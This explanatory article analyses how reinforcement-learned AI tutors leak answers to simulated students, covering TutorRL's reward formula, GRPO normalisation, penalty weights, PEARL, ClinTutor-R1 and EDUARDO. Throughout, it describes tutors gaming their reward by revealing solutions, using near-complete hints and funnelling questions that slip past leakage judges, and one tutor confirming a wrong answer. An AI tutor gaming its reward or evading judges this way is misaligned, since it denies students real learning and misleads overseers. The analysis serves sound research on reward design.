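# Answer leakage by AI tutors trained with penalties for revealing solutions

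## How a tutor is trained against a simulated student

An AI tutor is a language model that helps a student work through a problem in conversation by asking questions, giving hints and pointing out mistakes. General-purpose models tend to do this badly, and students who bring them homework tend to leave with the solution. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) attribute this to two stages of training. Models first learn from text that mostly puts an answer straight after a question. They are then trained on human ratings that reward each reply for being immediately helpful, which discourages questions that help only several turns later.

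Answer leakage means that the tutor gives the student the solution, or so much of it that the student has no real reasoning left to do. Developers can tell the tutor in its prompt to hold back, but a prompt cannot cover every teaching decision. They can also train a model to imitate good tutoring dialogues, though this makes it somewhat worse at mathematics. When Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues tried this in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), the model's score on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, fell from 75.4% to 66.0%.

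The main method proposed for training these tutors is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs, a program scores each one, and training raises the probability of those that scored well. The designer only has to specify how to score the result of teaching, not what good teaching looks like. For a tutor, the natural score is whether the simulated student can solve the problem afterwards. Telling the student the answer also raises that score, so designers subtract a penalty for doing so. Much of the work on leakage concerns how tutors behave under such a penalty.

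Researchers who study teaching have long asked how much a tutor should tell a student. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named this question the assistance dilemma in a 2007 review of experiments with Cognitive Tutors, a family of tutoring programs older than today's language models. A student who gets too little help stays stuck, while one who gets too much has nothing left to learn because the tutor has done the work. LearnLab's wiki entry *Assistance dilemma* describes one camp in education that favours direct instruction and another that favours discovery, and argues that declaring one of them right will not resolve the dilemma. The best amount of help depends on the goal of the lesson and on what the student already knows. So a tutor that never tells students anything is not obviously better than one that always does, and a low leakage rate is not by itself evidence of good teaching.

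### One training episode

The method of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, which later work calls TutorRL, uses two small open language models. The tutor starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The simulated student is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose parameters stay fixed throughout.

An episode begins with a problem from BigMath, a collection of over 250,000 mathematics problems that Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) assembled in *Big-Math* from school exams, competitions and earlier datasets. They kept problems with a single answer that a program can check, and rewrote or dropped multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the answers. They also had Llama-3.1-8B attempt problems 64 times each, mainly to remove those whose stated answer looked wrong. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues instead used these attempts to measure how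 difficult the problems are for their student. They took only problems that have a numerical answer and that the student model solves between 1% and 60% of the time, with 10,000 for training and 500 for testing. Most are near the hard end of that range. On average the student solves about 25% of the problems alone and the untrained tutor about 66%, so the tutor usually knows something that the student does not.

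Either the student or the tutor speaks first, chosen at random. If the student starts, it offers an attempted solution, which may be right, wrong or partly right. If the tutor starts, it draws an attempt out of the student. The tutor's prompt contains the problem but no answer key, so the tutor has to find the solution itself. (Some versions let it plan in "thinking" text that the student never sees.) The prompt tells the tutor to guide the student to a complete understanding and keep its messages short, and says that it "must not reveal the answer to the problem to the student". The student's prompt tells the model to act like a student and let the teacher guide it. It also says that a scored test will follow and that the student should collaborate because the teacher has more experience in mathematics. These instructions make the student rather compliant and unlikely to turn down an answer.

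The two models take turns until the tutor writes a marker that ends the conversation, or until they reach 16 turns in total. Then comes the test. The environment shows the student model the whole conversation, followed by an instruction to write a complete step-by-step solution with the final answer in a box. The problem is the one they have just discussed, which makes this a same-problem test. The student makes eight separate attempts, because a language model picks its words partly at random and a single attempt would say little. A program checks each boxed answer against the known one, and the score is the share that match:

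score = (correct answers after the dialogue) / 8

To report results, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also measure how often the student solves the problem when given only the problem. The solve-rate gain is the difference between the two rates, in percentage points.

The simulated student's parameters stay fixed, and it carries nothing over from one episode to the next. A dialogue can help it only by leaving text that it rereads during the test, whereas a child has no transcript to reread. Macina and colleagues, who train against the same fixed model, argue that its errors are mistakes the model really makes, while simulated students instructed to act confused produce staged errors and, according to earlier work they cite, learn unnaturally well. That seems a fair reason to prefer this student to one told to act confused, but it is not evidence that people would respond to the tutor in the same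 way. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues state that they trained against only one student model and have not validated the approach with real students.

### From a score to a changed tutor

A score is of little use to the training algorithm without something to compare it with. If the student gets four of eight attempts right, the tutoring may have been excellent on a hard problem or poor on an easy one.

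TutorRL uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model to solve mathematics problems, introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict how much reward to expect, and credits the first model for doing better than the prediction. GRPO drops the second model. It generates several outputs for the same question and uses their average reward as the expectation. In TutorRL each problem gets eight complete dialogues, all with the same side speaking first, and each dialogue receives one reward at its end. The algorithm converts the reward r of each dialogue into an advantage:

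advantage = (r − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then raises the probability of the tutor's words in dialogues with a positive advantage and lowers it in dialogues with a negative one. The student's words do not enter the update. All the tutor's words in a dialogue get the same advantage, whether they belong to a greeting or to the decisive hint, because the algorithm has no information about which sentence helped. It relies on many dialogues to distinguish the helpful sentences from the rest. Each batch contains 128 dialogues on 16 problems, and a full run makes around 300 updates over roughly two days on four graphics processors, at an estimated cost of $400.

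In an invented example, the tutor only asks questions in six of the eight dialogues, and after each of these the student solves the problem in two of eight attempts, a reward of 0.25. In the other two dialogues the tutor states the correct answer and all eight attempts succeed, a reward of 1. The group average is about 0.44 and the standard deviation about 0.32, so the two dialogues in which the tutor states the answer get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. After the update, the tutor is somewhat more likely to state the answer.

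Adding the same constant to all eight rewards in a group does not affect training. The student's success rate before the dialogue is the same for every dialogue in the group, so training the tutor on the student's success rate after the dialogue is equivalent to training it on the improvement.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the difference. If the questioning dialogues in the example had been much better, with six correct attempts out of eight, the advantages would still be +1.7 and −0.6. When a group has only two distinct rewards, the advantages depend only on which reward is higher and how many dialogues earned it. In practice, chance variation in the scores makes the effect less exact. Still, good questioning doesn't keep training from favoring telling when telling scores slightly higher.

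GRPO also has two limits on how much training changes the model. It restricts how much an update can gain by changing the probability of any one word, and it penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. TutorRL gives this penalty a weight of 0.001, compared with 0.04 in the original *DeepSeekMath* experiments, so the penalty probably does little to keep the tutor close to its earlier behavior.

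### Why telling pays

The setup described so far does not distinguish a student that worked out the answer from one that copied it. During the test, the student sees the whole dialogue and solves the same problem, so if the tutor stated the answer, the student can copy it. According to Macina and colleagues, TutorRL has this problem, and telling the student the answer is the easiest way to raise the reward under such a test.

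Noise in the score also puts honest guidance at a disadvantage. For a student with a one-in-four chance of solving the problem, a score based on eight attempts has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. This noise will often hide the effect of a well-chosen question that raises the chance from 25% to 35%. If the tutor states the correct answer, most of the eight attempts should succeed, and that result stands out in almost any group. Giving an answer is still risky for the tutor, because it solves only about two thirds of these problems and a student that copies a wrong answer will fail. On average, though, the tutor's answer is much more likely to be correct than the student's own.

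Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the effect of this reward alone by setting the leakage penalty to zero for one tutor. In their full method, a third language model judges the dialogue for leakage, and the tutor loses reward if the judge rejects it. They evaluated the tutor trained without the penalty on the 500 held-out problems. A judge from a different model family (Gemma3-27B) counted a dialogue as leaked if the tutor gave away the answer or worked through key steps without involving the student. The tutor raised the student's solve rate by 36.2 points and leaked the solution in 89.5% of dialogues. Before training, the same model had raised the solve rate by 11.3 points and leaked in 29.3%.

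One of the dialogues they print shows what this looks like. The problem asks for the sum of all x that satisfy

(x² − 5x + 5)^(x² + 4x − 60) = 1

In its first message, before the student has written anything, the tutor greets the student and proposes that they break the problem down together. It then lists the three ways a power can equal 1, solves each case and boxes the correct total, 3. In the test that follows, the student has to give a boxed number and can copy this one.

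Throughout training, the tutor's prompt included a ban on revealing the answer. A prompt affects how a model behaves at the start of training, but with the penalty set to zero, the reward had no term for obeying the ban, and training moved the tutor towards what was rewarded. The untrained tutor already broke the rule in 29.3% of dialogues, so an average group of eight contained two or three leaking dialogues, which is enough for GRPO to reinforce leaking.

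If the tutor only stated its own best answer and the student always copied it, the student's solve rate would rise from about 25% to about 66%, a gain of about 41 points. The no-penalty tutor's gain was 36.2 points, so much of it may have come from copying. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two rates are averages over the whole dataset and the student must have solved some problems on its own.

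The seven-billion-parameter tutor learned in training to produce its gain by telling, but stronger models can produce a similar gain with far less of it, unless the judge missed more of their telling. On the same problems and with the same judge, GPT-4o, prompted to act as a tutor but given no further training, produced a gain of 33.1 points and leaked in 35.2% of dialogues. The larger open model DeepSeek V3 produced a gain of 39.3 points and leaked in 46.6%.

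Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues write that real learning would show in a delayed test of whether the student can transfer what it learned, but they leave that test to future work. Instead, they kept testing the student on the same problem it was tutored on and penalized the tutor for revealing the solution.

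## How the penalty enters the reward

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues combine the student's test score with a verdict on the tutoring in one formula:

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) · λ

The first term, r_sol, is the share of the eight test attempts that the student gets right. The second depends on r_ped, which is 1 if all the judge models accept the dialogue and 0 if any of them rejects it. The designer chooses the penalty weight λ before training. If the judges all accept the dialogue, the second term is zero and the tutor earns r_sol. If any judge rejects it, the tutor earns r_sol − λ. At λ = 0.5, a rejection lowers the reward by as much as if the student had got four fewer of the eight attempts right.

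The penalty applies to rejected dialogues, and leakage is only one ground for rejection. Under one prompt, a judge checks whether the tutor revealed too much. Under another, which covers style, a judge should also reject dialogues in which the tutor writes overlong messages, does most of the talking or mixes languages.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also try a "hard" variant:

r = r_sol if the judges accept the dialogue
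r = −λ if they reject it

Under the weighted formula, a rejected dialogue still gets a higher reward if the student goes on to solve the problem, whereas the hard variant gives all rejected dialogues the same reward. In the hard variant, rejection lowers the reward by λ + r_sol, because it removes the credit for the student's answers as well as subtracting λ. The hard variant therefore penalizes leaking even at λ = 0, while the weighted formula does not. EDUARDO, the later training recipe of Macina and colleagues, likewise gives a fixed low reward to any dialogue that fails its leakage check.

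### When leaking still pays

Suppose that a way of tutoring leads to an average solve rate s and that the judges reject it with probability p. Under the weighted formula its average reward is s − λp. A leaking strategy L then earns more than a guiding strategy G when

s_L − λ · p_L > s_G − λ · p_G

which rearranges to

s_L − s_G > λ · (p_L − p_G)

Leaking pays if the extra solve rate exceeds λ times the extra chance of rejection. As long as the judges reject the leak more often than the guidance, the two strategies break even at

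λ = (s_L − s_G) / (p_L − p_G)

An invented example shows what follows. A tutor can teach a problem in three ways. Guidance leads to a solve rate of 0.25, and the judges never reject it. Open telling leads to 0.75, and the judges always reject it. A near-complete hint, which leaves only arithmetic or restating to the student, leads to 0.65, and the judges reject it 10% of the time. The average rewards are:

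| Penalty weight λ | Guidance | Near-complete hint | Open telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.55 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −3.25 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | −4.25 |

Open telling earns the most only when λ is below about 0.11. The near-complete hint earns the most from there up to λ = 4, and guidance earns the most only above 4. A designer who compared guidance with open telling alone would find that guidance earns more above λ = 0.5, and might think a weight of 1 was more than enough. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues report weights from 0 to 1.5, and in this example the hint is the best strategy over most of that range.

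The formula includes the judges' verdict but not how much of the solution the tutor gave away, so the penalty favors leaks that the judges miss. A better judge therefore has the same effect as a larger λ. If the judges caught half of the near-complete hints instead of a tenth, guidance would earn the higher reward once λ exceeded 0.8. If they caught only one in fifty, λ would have to exceed 20.

Wrongly rejecting guidance matters just as much. If the judges also reject 5% of the guiding dialogues, a hint is only 5 percentage points more likely to be rejected than guidance, and the break-even weight rises from 4 to 8. If they reject guidance as often as hints, no weight makes guidance the better choice. This could happen in TutorRL because of the prompt about style, since patient guidance can take many messages, some of them long, while a hint that almost finishes the problem is short.

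The hard variant changes these numbers only a little. If the hint works equally well whether or not the judges catch it, its average reward is 0.9 × 0.65 − 0.1λ, and guidance earns more once λ exceeds 3.35 instead of 4. The threshold drops only because the tutor loses the 0.65 when the judges catch a hint.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues remark that as λ goes to infinity, only pedagogy matters, and the student might then solve fewer problems but actually learn how to solve them. The formula implies only the first claim. When λ is very large, the reward favors whatever the judges are least likely to reject, which could be good guidance or polite replies that give no useful help. Only the solve rate distinguishes the two, and its effect on the reward is then negligible.

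The same trade-off can also arise when researchers rank finished tutors. *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026), which trains a Socratic tutor with GRPO, ranks systems by their success score minus half their leak rate. A tutor can thus offset ten more points of leakage with five more points of success. The test detects leaks with a fixed set of keywords for each item, so a hint that avoids them does not lower the score. The test also has only 30 items, and the paper treats differences below 0.10 as merely indicative.

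### What GRPO does to the penalty weight

These break-even values assume training follows the average reward. GRPO instead computes advantages within a group of eight dialogues, so the effect of λ depends on how many of the eight the judges reject.

If all eight dialogues in a group are rejected, each loses the same λ, so the penalty cancels out of the advantages. The dialogue with the highest solve rate still gets the highest advantage, and it is probably the one in which the tutor revealed the most. Training then pushes the tutor towards revealing solutions exactly as it would without a penalty.

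How often the judges reject all eight dialogues in a group depends on how often the tutor leaks the solution. If they rejected dialogues at the untrained tutor's leak rate of 29.3%, on every problem and independently of each other, they would reject all eight in fewer than one in 10,000 groups. At 89.5%, the leak rate of the tutor trained without a penalty, they would reject all eight in about 41% of groups. A penalty added only after a tutor had learned to give solutions away would therefore be ineffective in many groups. Real leak rates differ between problems, so even at the start of training, fully rejected groups will be more common on problems where the tutor tends to give the solution away.

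When all eight dialogues in a group leak the solution, the hard variant gives each a reward of −λ. Every reward then equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the tutor learns nothing from the group. This is better than training the tutor to reveal solutions, but it also means the tutor cannot learn which of the leaking dialogues came closest to guiding the student.

When the tutor leaks the answer in all eight dialogues of a group, a small format term may still make their rewards differ. TutorRL adds 0.1 to the reward when the tutor ends the conversation before the turn limit. If this bonus also applies to rejected dialogues, and four of the eight receive it, the standard deviation of the group is 0.05 and the advantages are +1 and −1. Because the advantages are scaled by the standard deviation, this small bonus trains the tutor to end conversations as strongly as a larger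 reward difference would.

If the judges accept all eight dialogues, λ has no effect either. These groups become more common as the tutor learns to avoid rejection. At a rejection rate of 5%, about two thirds of groups contain no rejection. Only the solve rate ranks the dialogues in these groups, so a dialogue with a hint the judges missed ranks above one with honest guidance.

That leaves the mixed groups. The next table continues the invented example with a group in which the tutor guides in four dialogues, gives a near-complete hint in two and tells openly in two. The judges accept both hints and reject both tellings. For simplicity each dialogue scores exactly its average solve rate. The table gives the advantages:

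| Penalty weight λ | Guidance | Near-complete hint | Open telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.99 | +0.77 | +1.21 |
| 0.5 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | +0.08 | +1.33 | −1.49 |
| 1.5 | +0.29 | +1.06 | −1.64 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.74 | −1.72 |
| 10 | +0.54 | +0.64 | −1.73 |

Going from no penalty to λ = 1 turns open telling from the most encouraged behavior into the most discouraged one. Going from 1.5 to 10 barely affects it. The reason is that λ enters the standard deviation as well as the difference from the average. When λ is large, it dominates both and cancels. If the judges reject k of the eight dialogues, the advantages approach

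accepted: +√(k / (8 − k))
rejected: −√((8 − k) / k)

and neither expression contains λ. Only acceptance or rejection matters, and the student's success hardly counts. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn written music into programs, describes the general effect: when a designer adds several rewards together before normalizing, the one that varies most can dominate the result.

In the hint column, a moderate penalty of 0.5 encourages the near-complete hint more than no penalty does, because openly telling the answer no longer competes with it. Larger penalties reduce the hint's lead over guidance in this group but never reverse it, since both passed the judges.

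GRPO also limits how much a large λ can deter hints when the judges catch only some of them. With eight dialogues in a group, no advantage can fall below about −2.65, however large the penalty. If a group has four guiding dialogues and four near-complete hints, and the judges reject each hint 10% of the time, there is a 66% chance that they reject none. Each hint then gets an advantage of +1 and each guiding dialogue gets −1. There is a 29% chance that they reject exactly one hint. With a very large λ, that hint gets −2.65, and the other seven dialogues, including the three hints that passed, get +0.38 each. Averaged over all outcomes, a hint gets about +0.5 and a guiding dialogue about −0.5. A smaller λ puts the hints further ahead.

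So no penalty weight makes training favor guidance in this group, even though guidance has the higher average reward when λ is above 4. The judges would have to catch about one hint in four before any λ could make training favor guidance. Chance variation in the test scores would narrow the gap somewhat, and other mixtures of dialogues give different numbers, but the limit on the penalty comes from the algorithm.

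Intermediate weights carry a different risk, which is that GRPO can amplify noise. At λ = 0.5, guidance and open telling have the same average reward in the example. If a group contains only these two kinds of response, the remaining differences in reward come from chance variation in the student's test, and GRPO scales them up to the size that real differences would have. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes the same problem for summed rewards in general, where two components that move in opposite directions can cancel until mostly noise is left.

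Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, tested whether changing a weight has the intended effect. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems correctly and to keep its responses under 4,000 tokens (the word fragments a model writes in). Under GRPO, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses on AIME, a set of competition problems, by less than half a percentage point, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

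They attribute this to the model maximizing the easier reward first, almost regardless of the weights. This mechanism differs from the cancellation of λ, and their task is not tutoring. Still, the experiment supports the more general caution that a designer cannot infer the strength of a preference from the weight in the formula.

Some variants of GRPO leave out the division by the standard deviation, which would let λ keep its full size. The break-even weight in the invented example would then be 4 again. Liu and colleagues tried GRPO without the division on a smaller model learning to call software tools. Accuracy was close to that of ordinary GRPO, but none of the outputs had the required format, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO. A tutor trained without the division might therefore lose some other part of the reward.

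Liu and colleagues got better results by making one reward conditional on another. They gave the model credit for a short response only if the answer was also correct, and the weight on length then had a steadier effect. In TutorRL's hard variant, the tutor likewise gets credit for the student's success only if the judges accept the dialogue. This puts the judges' acceptance ahead of the student's success, but it does not help with hints that reveal too much but that the judges still accept.

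### Leakage as one score among eight

A designer can also normalize each reward separately and then combine them. Liu and colleagues propose this as a replacement for GRPO's approach, which normalizes the rewards after summing them. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to tutoring. Its tutor starts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters. The tutor first learns to imitate 193,000 dialogue samples from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and then trains by reinforcement learning with a simulated student.

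PEARL has no test after the dialogue. A judge model scores the whole conversation on eight dimensions:

- accuracy
- leakage control
- completeness
- cognitive load
- Socratic guidance
- encouragement of reflection
- adaptation to the student
- emotional support

If the tutor stops too early or skips key steps, the judge marks the dialogue as incomplete, and the dialogue scores zero on every dimension. Otherwise, the method rounds each score to one of five levels. It compares dialogues in groups of eight that share the same problem and starting student, and slightly reduces the scores of those that take more turns than the shortest complete dialogue in their group. It then computes an advantage for each dimension within the group and averages the advantages across the eight dimensions.

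Without a test, the reward for copying described earlier disappears. The tutor still has some incentive to reveal answers, because an incomplete dialogue gets zero reward and completeness includes helping the student reach the right answer. If the student is stuck, the tutor could avoid the zero by supplying the missing step, though it would lose one of the eight scores.

The judge checks whether the tutor prematurely revealed the final answer, supplied key calculations or took over the student's core reasoning. Leakage is full if the tutor gives the answer or the decisive derivation before the student has had a proper chance to think. It is partial if the tutor gives such specific hints, or so few candidate answers, that the student only has to verify something. Open questions, general strategies and summaries after the solution do not count as leakage. A direct explanation need not count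 either once the student has made enough attempts, remains stuck or asks for one.

This definition explicitly covers near-complete hints, and the graded score, unlike a yes-or-no verdict, can distinguish them from openly telling the answer. The exceptions make sense because some students do need to be told. They may also leave a loophole, because a tutor could give poor hints until the student is stuck and then explain everything. Chang and colleagues do not report that this happened.

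Chang and colleagues normalize the eight dimensions separately and weight them equally, so leakage makes up a fixed one eighth of the final advantage, however much the other scores vary. Separate normalization also lets a designer use weights to change which responses the reward favors. In the invented group of four guiding dialogues and four hints, no λ could reverse the preference for hints under GRPO, but a designer who normalized the solve rate and the verdict separately could reverse it by giving the verdict about seven times the weight of the solve rate.

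With equal weights, however, good scores on other dimensions can offset a leak. A dialogue that scores two standard deviations below its group's mean on leakage breaks even if it scores 0.29 standard deviations above the mean on each of the other seven dimensions. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training agents to act as caregivers, raises this objection to normalizing rewards separately when one of them is for safety. In its hypothetical example, an agent that commits a safety violation but scores 8 on its goal may receive a higher total reward than a safe agent that scores 5. The same arithmetic applies to PEARL. This is acceptable if designers are willing to accept some leakage in exchange for warmth or brevity, but they need a gate if they consider avoiding leakage a condition for teaching at all.

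According to the judges' scores, the method reduced leakage considerably. Gemini-3.1-Pro, which was not used in the training, gave the starting model 41.1 for leakage control and the trained tutor 76.5, where higher is better. Among the general-purpose models without this training, GPT-5.1 received 51.6 and Gemini-3-Flash 80.4. These are quality scores, so they can't be converted into the percentages of leaking dialogues that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues report.

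The judge used in training gave both models higher scores, 63.8 before and 89.3 after. The improvement is therefore larger under the outside judge, which suggests that the tutor did not merely learn what the training judge misses. However, both judges apply similar criteria, and the outside judge comes from the same model family as the model that labeled the training judge's data.

Chang and colleagues also added the parts of the method one at a time and had the training judge score each version:

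| Version | Leakage control | Average of all eight | Rounds per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.8 | 79.6 | 5.3 |
| After imitation | 75.9 | 81.5 | 6.8 |
| Plus plain reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 88.6 | 16.7 |
| Plus separate normalization | 84.7 | 91.0 | 16.4 |
| Plus rounding of scores | 84.7 | 92.1 | 15.0 |
| Plus turn penalty | 89.3 | 92.9 | 6.9 |

Almost half of the improvement in leakage control came from imitation, before any reinforcement learning. Plain reinforcement learning then raised the overall average by seven points, while leakage control fell from 75.9 to 74.1. That drop is small enough to be chance, but it fits the worry that other rewards outweigh the leakage reward when a method does not normalize each one separately. When Chang and colleagues normalized them separately, leakage control rose by 10.6 points, which is harder to dismiss as chance, and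 the average rose by only 2.4. The turn penalty also helped, possibly because a 15-round conversation gives the tutor more chances to leak the answer.

None of these figures measures what the student could do afterwards. Experienced teachers compared dialogues without knowing which model produced them. They preferred the trained tutor in 64% of cases and the starting model in 31%. That is evidence that the tutoring looks better, but it doesn't show how much reducing leakage lowers student success.

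### Early diagnoses in clinical tutoring

In *ClinTutor-R1*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) encountered the incentive to reveal answers in medical teaching. Their tutor leads a group of simulated medical students through a patient's case. In early experiments, they used a reward that emphasized whether the group eventually reached the correct diagnosis. The tutor learned to reveal the diagnosis prematurely, so the students no longer had to examine the evidence or discuss their doubts. They call this the "spoiler shortcut". They do not report how often it occurred, but it matches the behavior of the TutorRL tutor trained without a penalty, which taught mathematics to a single student.

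Their remedy changes what the tutor is rewarded for. In the final version, a judge model scores the tutor's output against criteria for structure, analysis of the students, and clinical accuracy and safety. One criterion is whether the tutor's guidance is an open-ended question to the whole group "rather than a statement or answer". No criterion covers whether the group reached the diagnosis. A tutor that gives the answer away therefore scores poorly on the guidance criterion and no longer gains anything from the group's success. This largely removes the incentive to give the answer away, whereas TutorRL keeps that incentive and counters it with a penalty.

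The criterion has a weakness because a question can contain the answer. For example, "Which of these findings point to pneumonia?" is phrased as an open-ended question but reveals the diagnosis. Whether a tutor can earn reward this way depends on how strictly the judge applies the criterion.

He and colleagues also use a veto. If the tutor makes a medical error, gives unsafe guidance or produces output with a broken structure, its reward is −15 regardless of its other scores. Revealing the diagnosis does not trigger the veto and lowers only the ordinary score. The veto applied to 8–12% of outputs early in training and to fewer than 2% later. Because they train with GRPO, a −15 in a group dominates the standard deviation, as a large λ does, and the difference between asking and telling has little effect in that group. The difference has more effect as vetoes become rare.

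They then removed parts of the reward and had GPT-4.1 score the resulting tutors out of 10 on one of their two test sets. Removing the criteria on structure, which include the one on open-ended questions, lowered the score for teaching strategy from 8.33 to 7.95. Removing the veto barely changed that score (8.30) but lowered the score for medical professionalism and safety from 8.26 to 6.92. The veto evidently protected safety, while the ordinary criteria did more for the style of teaching. The score for teaching strategy covers the handling of group discussion as well as Socratic questioning, so its fall of 0.38 is at best indirect evidence of how often the tutor gave the diagnosis away.

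## Near-complete hints and step-by-step questions

Tutors can give solutions away through questions in mathematics as well as in medicine. They can do so in several ways, which leave the student different amounts of work. The student has to decide what to do next and then do it, and in most problems deciding is harder. Macina and colleagues make the same distinction in the prompt for their EDUARDO tutor, where they tell it to leave the student "the decisions, not just the calculations".

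### Five ways to give most of the solution away

In an invented example, a student must find the perimeter of a rectangle that is 3 cm longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 cm². Working alone, the student has to call the width w, write w(w + 3) = 40 and rearrange this to w² + 3w − 40 = 0. The solutions are 5 and −8. The student discards −8, because a width cannot be negative, and adds up the sides to get 26 cm. The table lists five kinds of help, starting with the kind that leaves the student least to do.

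| Form | What the tutor writes | What the student still does |
|---|---|---|
| Answer inside a question | "Do you see why the perimeter has to be 26?" | Agrees |
| Last calculation handed over | "The sides are 5 and 8. What is 5 + 8 + 5 + 8?" | One sum |
| All steps laid out except the arithmetic | "Put w² + 3w − 40 = 0 into the quadratic formula, keep the positive solution, add 3 for the length, then double the sum of the two sides. What do you get?" | Several calculations, no decisions |
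| Funnelling over many turns | "How do you write 3 more than w?" Later: "What do you multiply to get the area?" Later: "Which two numbers multiply to −40 and add up to 3?" | Small calculations and some recall, no decisions |
| Key method named | "What equation do you get if you call the width w?" | Sets up the equation, solves it, chooses the right solution and finds the perimeter |

The order is approximate, and the last row's place in it depends most on the problem. In x⁴ − 5x² + 4 = 0, nearly all the difficulty is in seeing that u = x² turns the equation into a quadratic. A tutor that names this substitution leaves the student only routine work.

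Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues report that tutors trained with a low penalty took shortcuts that included giving away fragments of the answer, such as "2+3=?". They do not count these fragments or print a dialogue in which a low-penalty tutor gives one.

The paper includes an example in which a tutor trained with the hard variant of the penalty names the method, but presents it as an example without leakage. The problem gives two perpendicular vectors, (x − 1, 2) and (4, y), and asks for the minimum of 9^x + 3^y. The tutor opens by asking the student to find a relationship between x and y and reminding them that the dot product of perpendicular vectors must be zero. The student then only has to write 4(x − 1) + 2y = 0, which simplifies to 2x + y = 2.

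The hint leaves the harder half of the problem to the student, who still has to notice that 9^x is 3^(2x), so that the two terms always multiply to 3² = 9, and that two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Both terms are then 3, and the minimum is 6. Although the hint gives away only one step, EDUARDO's leakage judge would probably still reject it, because its rules forbid naming the key method or formula before the student has attempted anything.

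A dialogue with the largest EDUARDO tutor, which has 27 billion parameters, shows mild funnelling. Macina and colleagues print the dialogue to show what training improved. The student has to find the third term of a sequence that begins 2, 6 and triples each time. The tutor asks for the second term and for what the problem says to do between terms. After the student answers both questions, the tutor asks what to do with the 6, and the student replies that six times three is eighteen. Each question has one sensible reply, and the student can copy some of the replies from the problem. The untrained model was just as narrow, stating that tripling 2 gives 6 and asking what to do next. A problem this short leaves the student little to decide anyway, so the example shows funnelling but does not show that it did harm.

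EDUARDO's leakage judge is instructed to reject questions that contain the answer and full plans that leave only arithmetic. The evidence for these two forms of leakage is that instruction rather than an example dialogue. Macina and colleagues evidently thought them likely enough to forbid, but do not report how often tutors produce them. During development, they observed a similar form of leakage, echo laundering, in which the tutor tells the student the answer and then asks the student to repeat it.

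### The calculator dialogue

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present another dialogue as an example of good guidance. The tutor was trained at λ = 0.75, a weight they describe as giving balanced results. In the problem, someone means to press the x² key on a calculator but presses √x and gets 9. The task is to find what the x² key would have given. Since √81 = 9, the number entered was 81, and the correct answer is 81² = 6561.

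The tutor begins well by asking what the student can conclude about the number entered. The simulated student replies that it must be a perfect square, because the square root of a perfect square gives back the original number. That reason is wrong, since the square root of 81 is 9, not 81, and the reply does not yet identify the number. The tutor praises it anyway, then takes the decisive step itself by stating that the original number must be 9². It asks the student to calculate 9², and the student writes 81. As with the hint "2+3=?", the student only has to do the arithmetic.

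The tutor now says that the x² key would have given 81. It adds that "we're not giving the answer away" and asks what the answer should have been. The student replies that it should be the number originally entered, 81. The tutor congratulates the student for working this out alone.

But 81 is wrong, because it is the number entered and the problem asks for that number's square. The student has to decide to square 9 to recover the number entered, and then to square that number because x² was the intended key. The tutor made one of these decisions for the student, and the other was missed. In the last message, the student wrote that the x² key returns the number entered, which is false, and the tutor confirmed it. The caption praises the tutor for guiding the student without directly giving the answer, but doesn't mention that the answer is wrong.

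Whether the tutor leaked the solution depends on the definition of a leak. The tutor never stated 6561, so a check for the correct answer would find nothing. A definition that includes key steps would count the squaring of 9 as a leak. The tutor also presented 81 as the answer and then asked for it, which would have been an obvious leak if 81 had been right.

The paper also uses this problem in a bad example, where DeepSeek V3, without any tutoring training, solves everything in its first message. It rechecks 6561 because the number seems very large, gets the same result, and gives it as the final answer. The student then correctly explains that the number entered was 81 and that the right key would have given 6561. The "bad" label is fair because DeepSeek reveals the full solution. However, its student ends with the right answer and a sound explanation, while the student in the good example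 ends with a wrong answer and is praised.

The weighted reward can rank such dialogues either way, depending on λ. If the judges accept the good example and the student copies its wrong answer, 81, in all eight test attempts, the reward is 0. If the judges reject a dialogue like DeepSeek's and the student copies the correct answer, 6561, every time, the reward is 1 − λ, or 0.25 at λ = 0.75. When λ exceeds 1, this reward is negative, so the accepted dialogue with the wrong answer gets the higher reward. Neither of TutorRL's judge prompts includes a check of the mathematics, so only the test can reveal the error.

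A single dialogue cannot show how common this is. It is still telling that researchers who study tutoring chose it as a success.

### Why each question looks harmless

The individual messages in the calculator dialogue contain an open question, some encouragement, a small calculation and an invitation to draw the conclusion, all of which good teachers use. The tutor gives the solution away mainly by choosing what to ask next. When it asks "What do you multiply to get the area?" in the rectangle problem, it does not state the answer, but it does tell the student to start from the area. By the last question, the tutor has given the student the whole plan for the solution through the order of its questions.

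Judging each message separately would therefore miss a lot of leakage. If a judge rejects any message that reveals more than a third of the solution, a tutor could still reveal all of it by asking six questions that each reveal a sixth.

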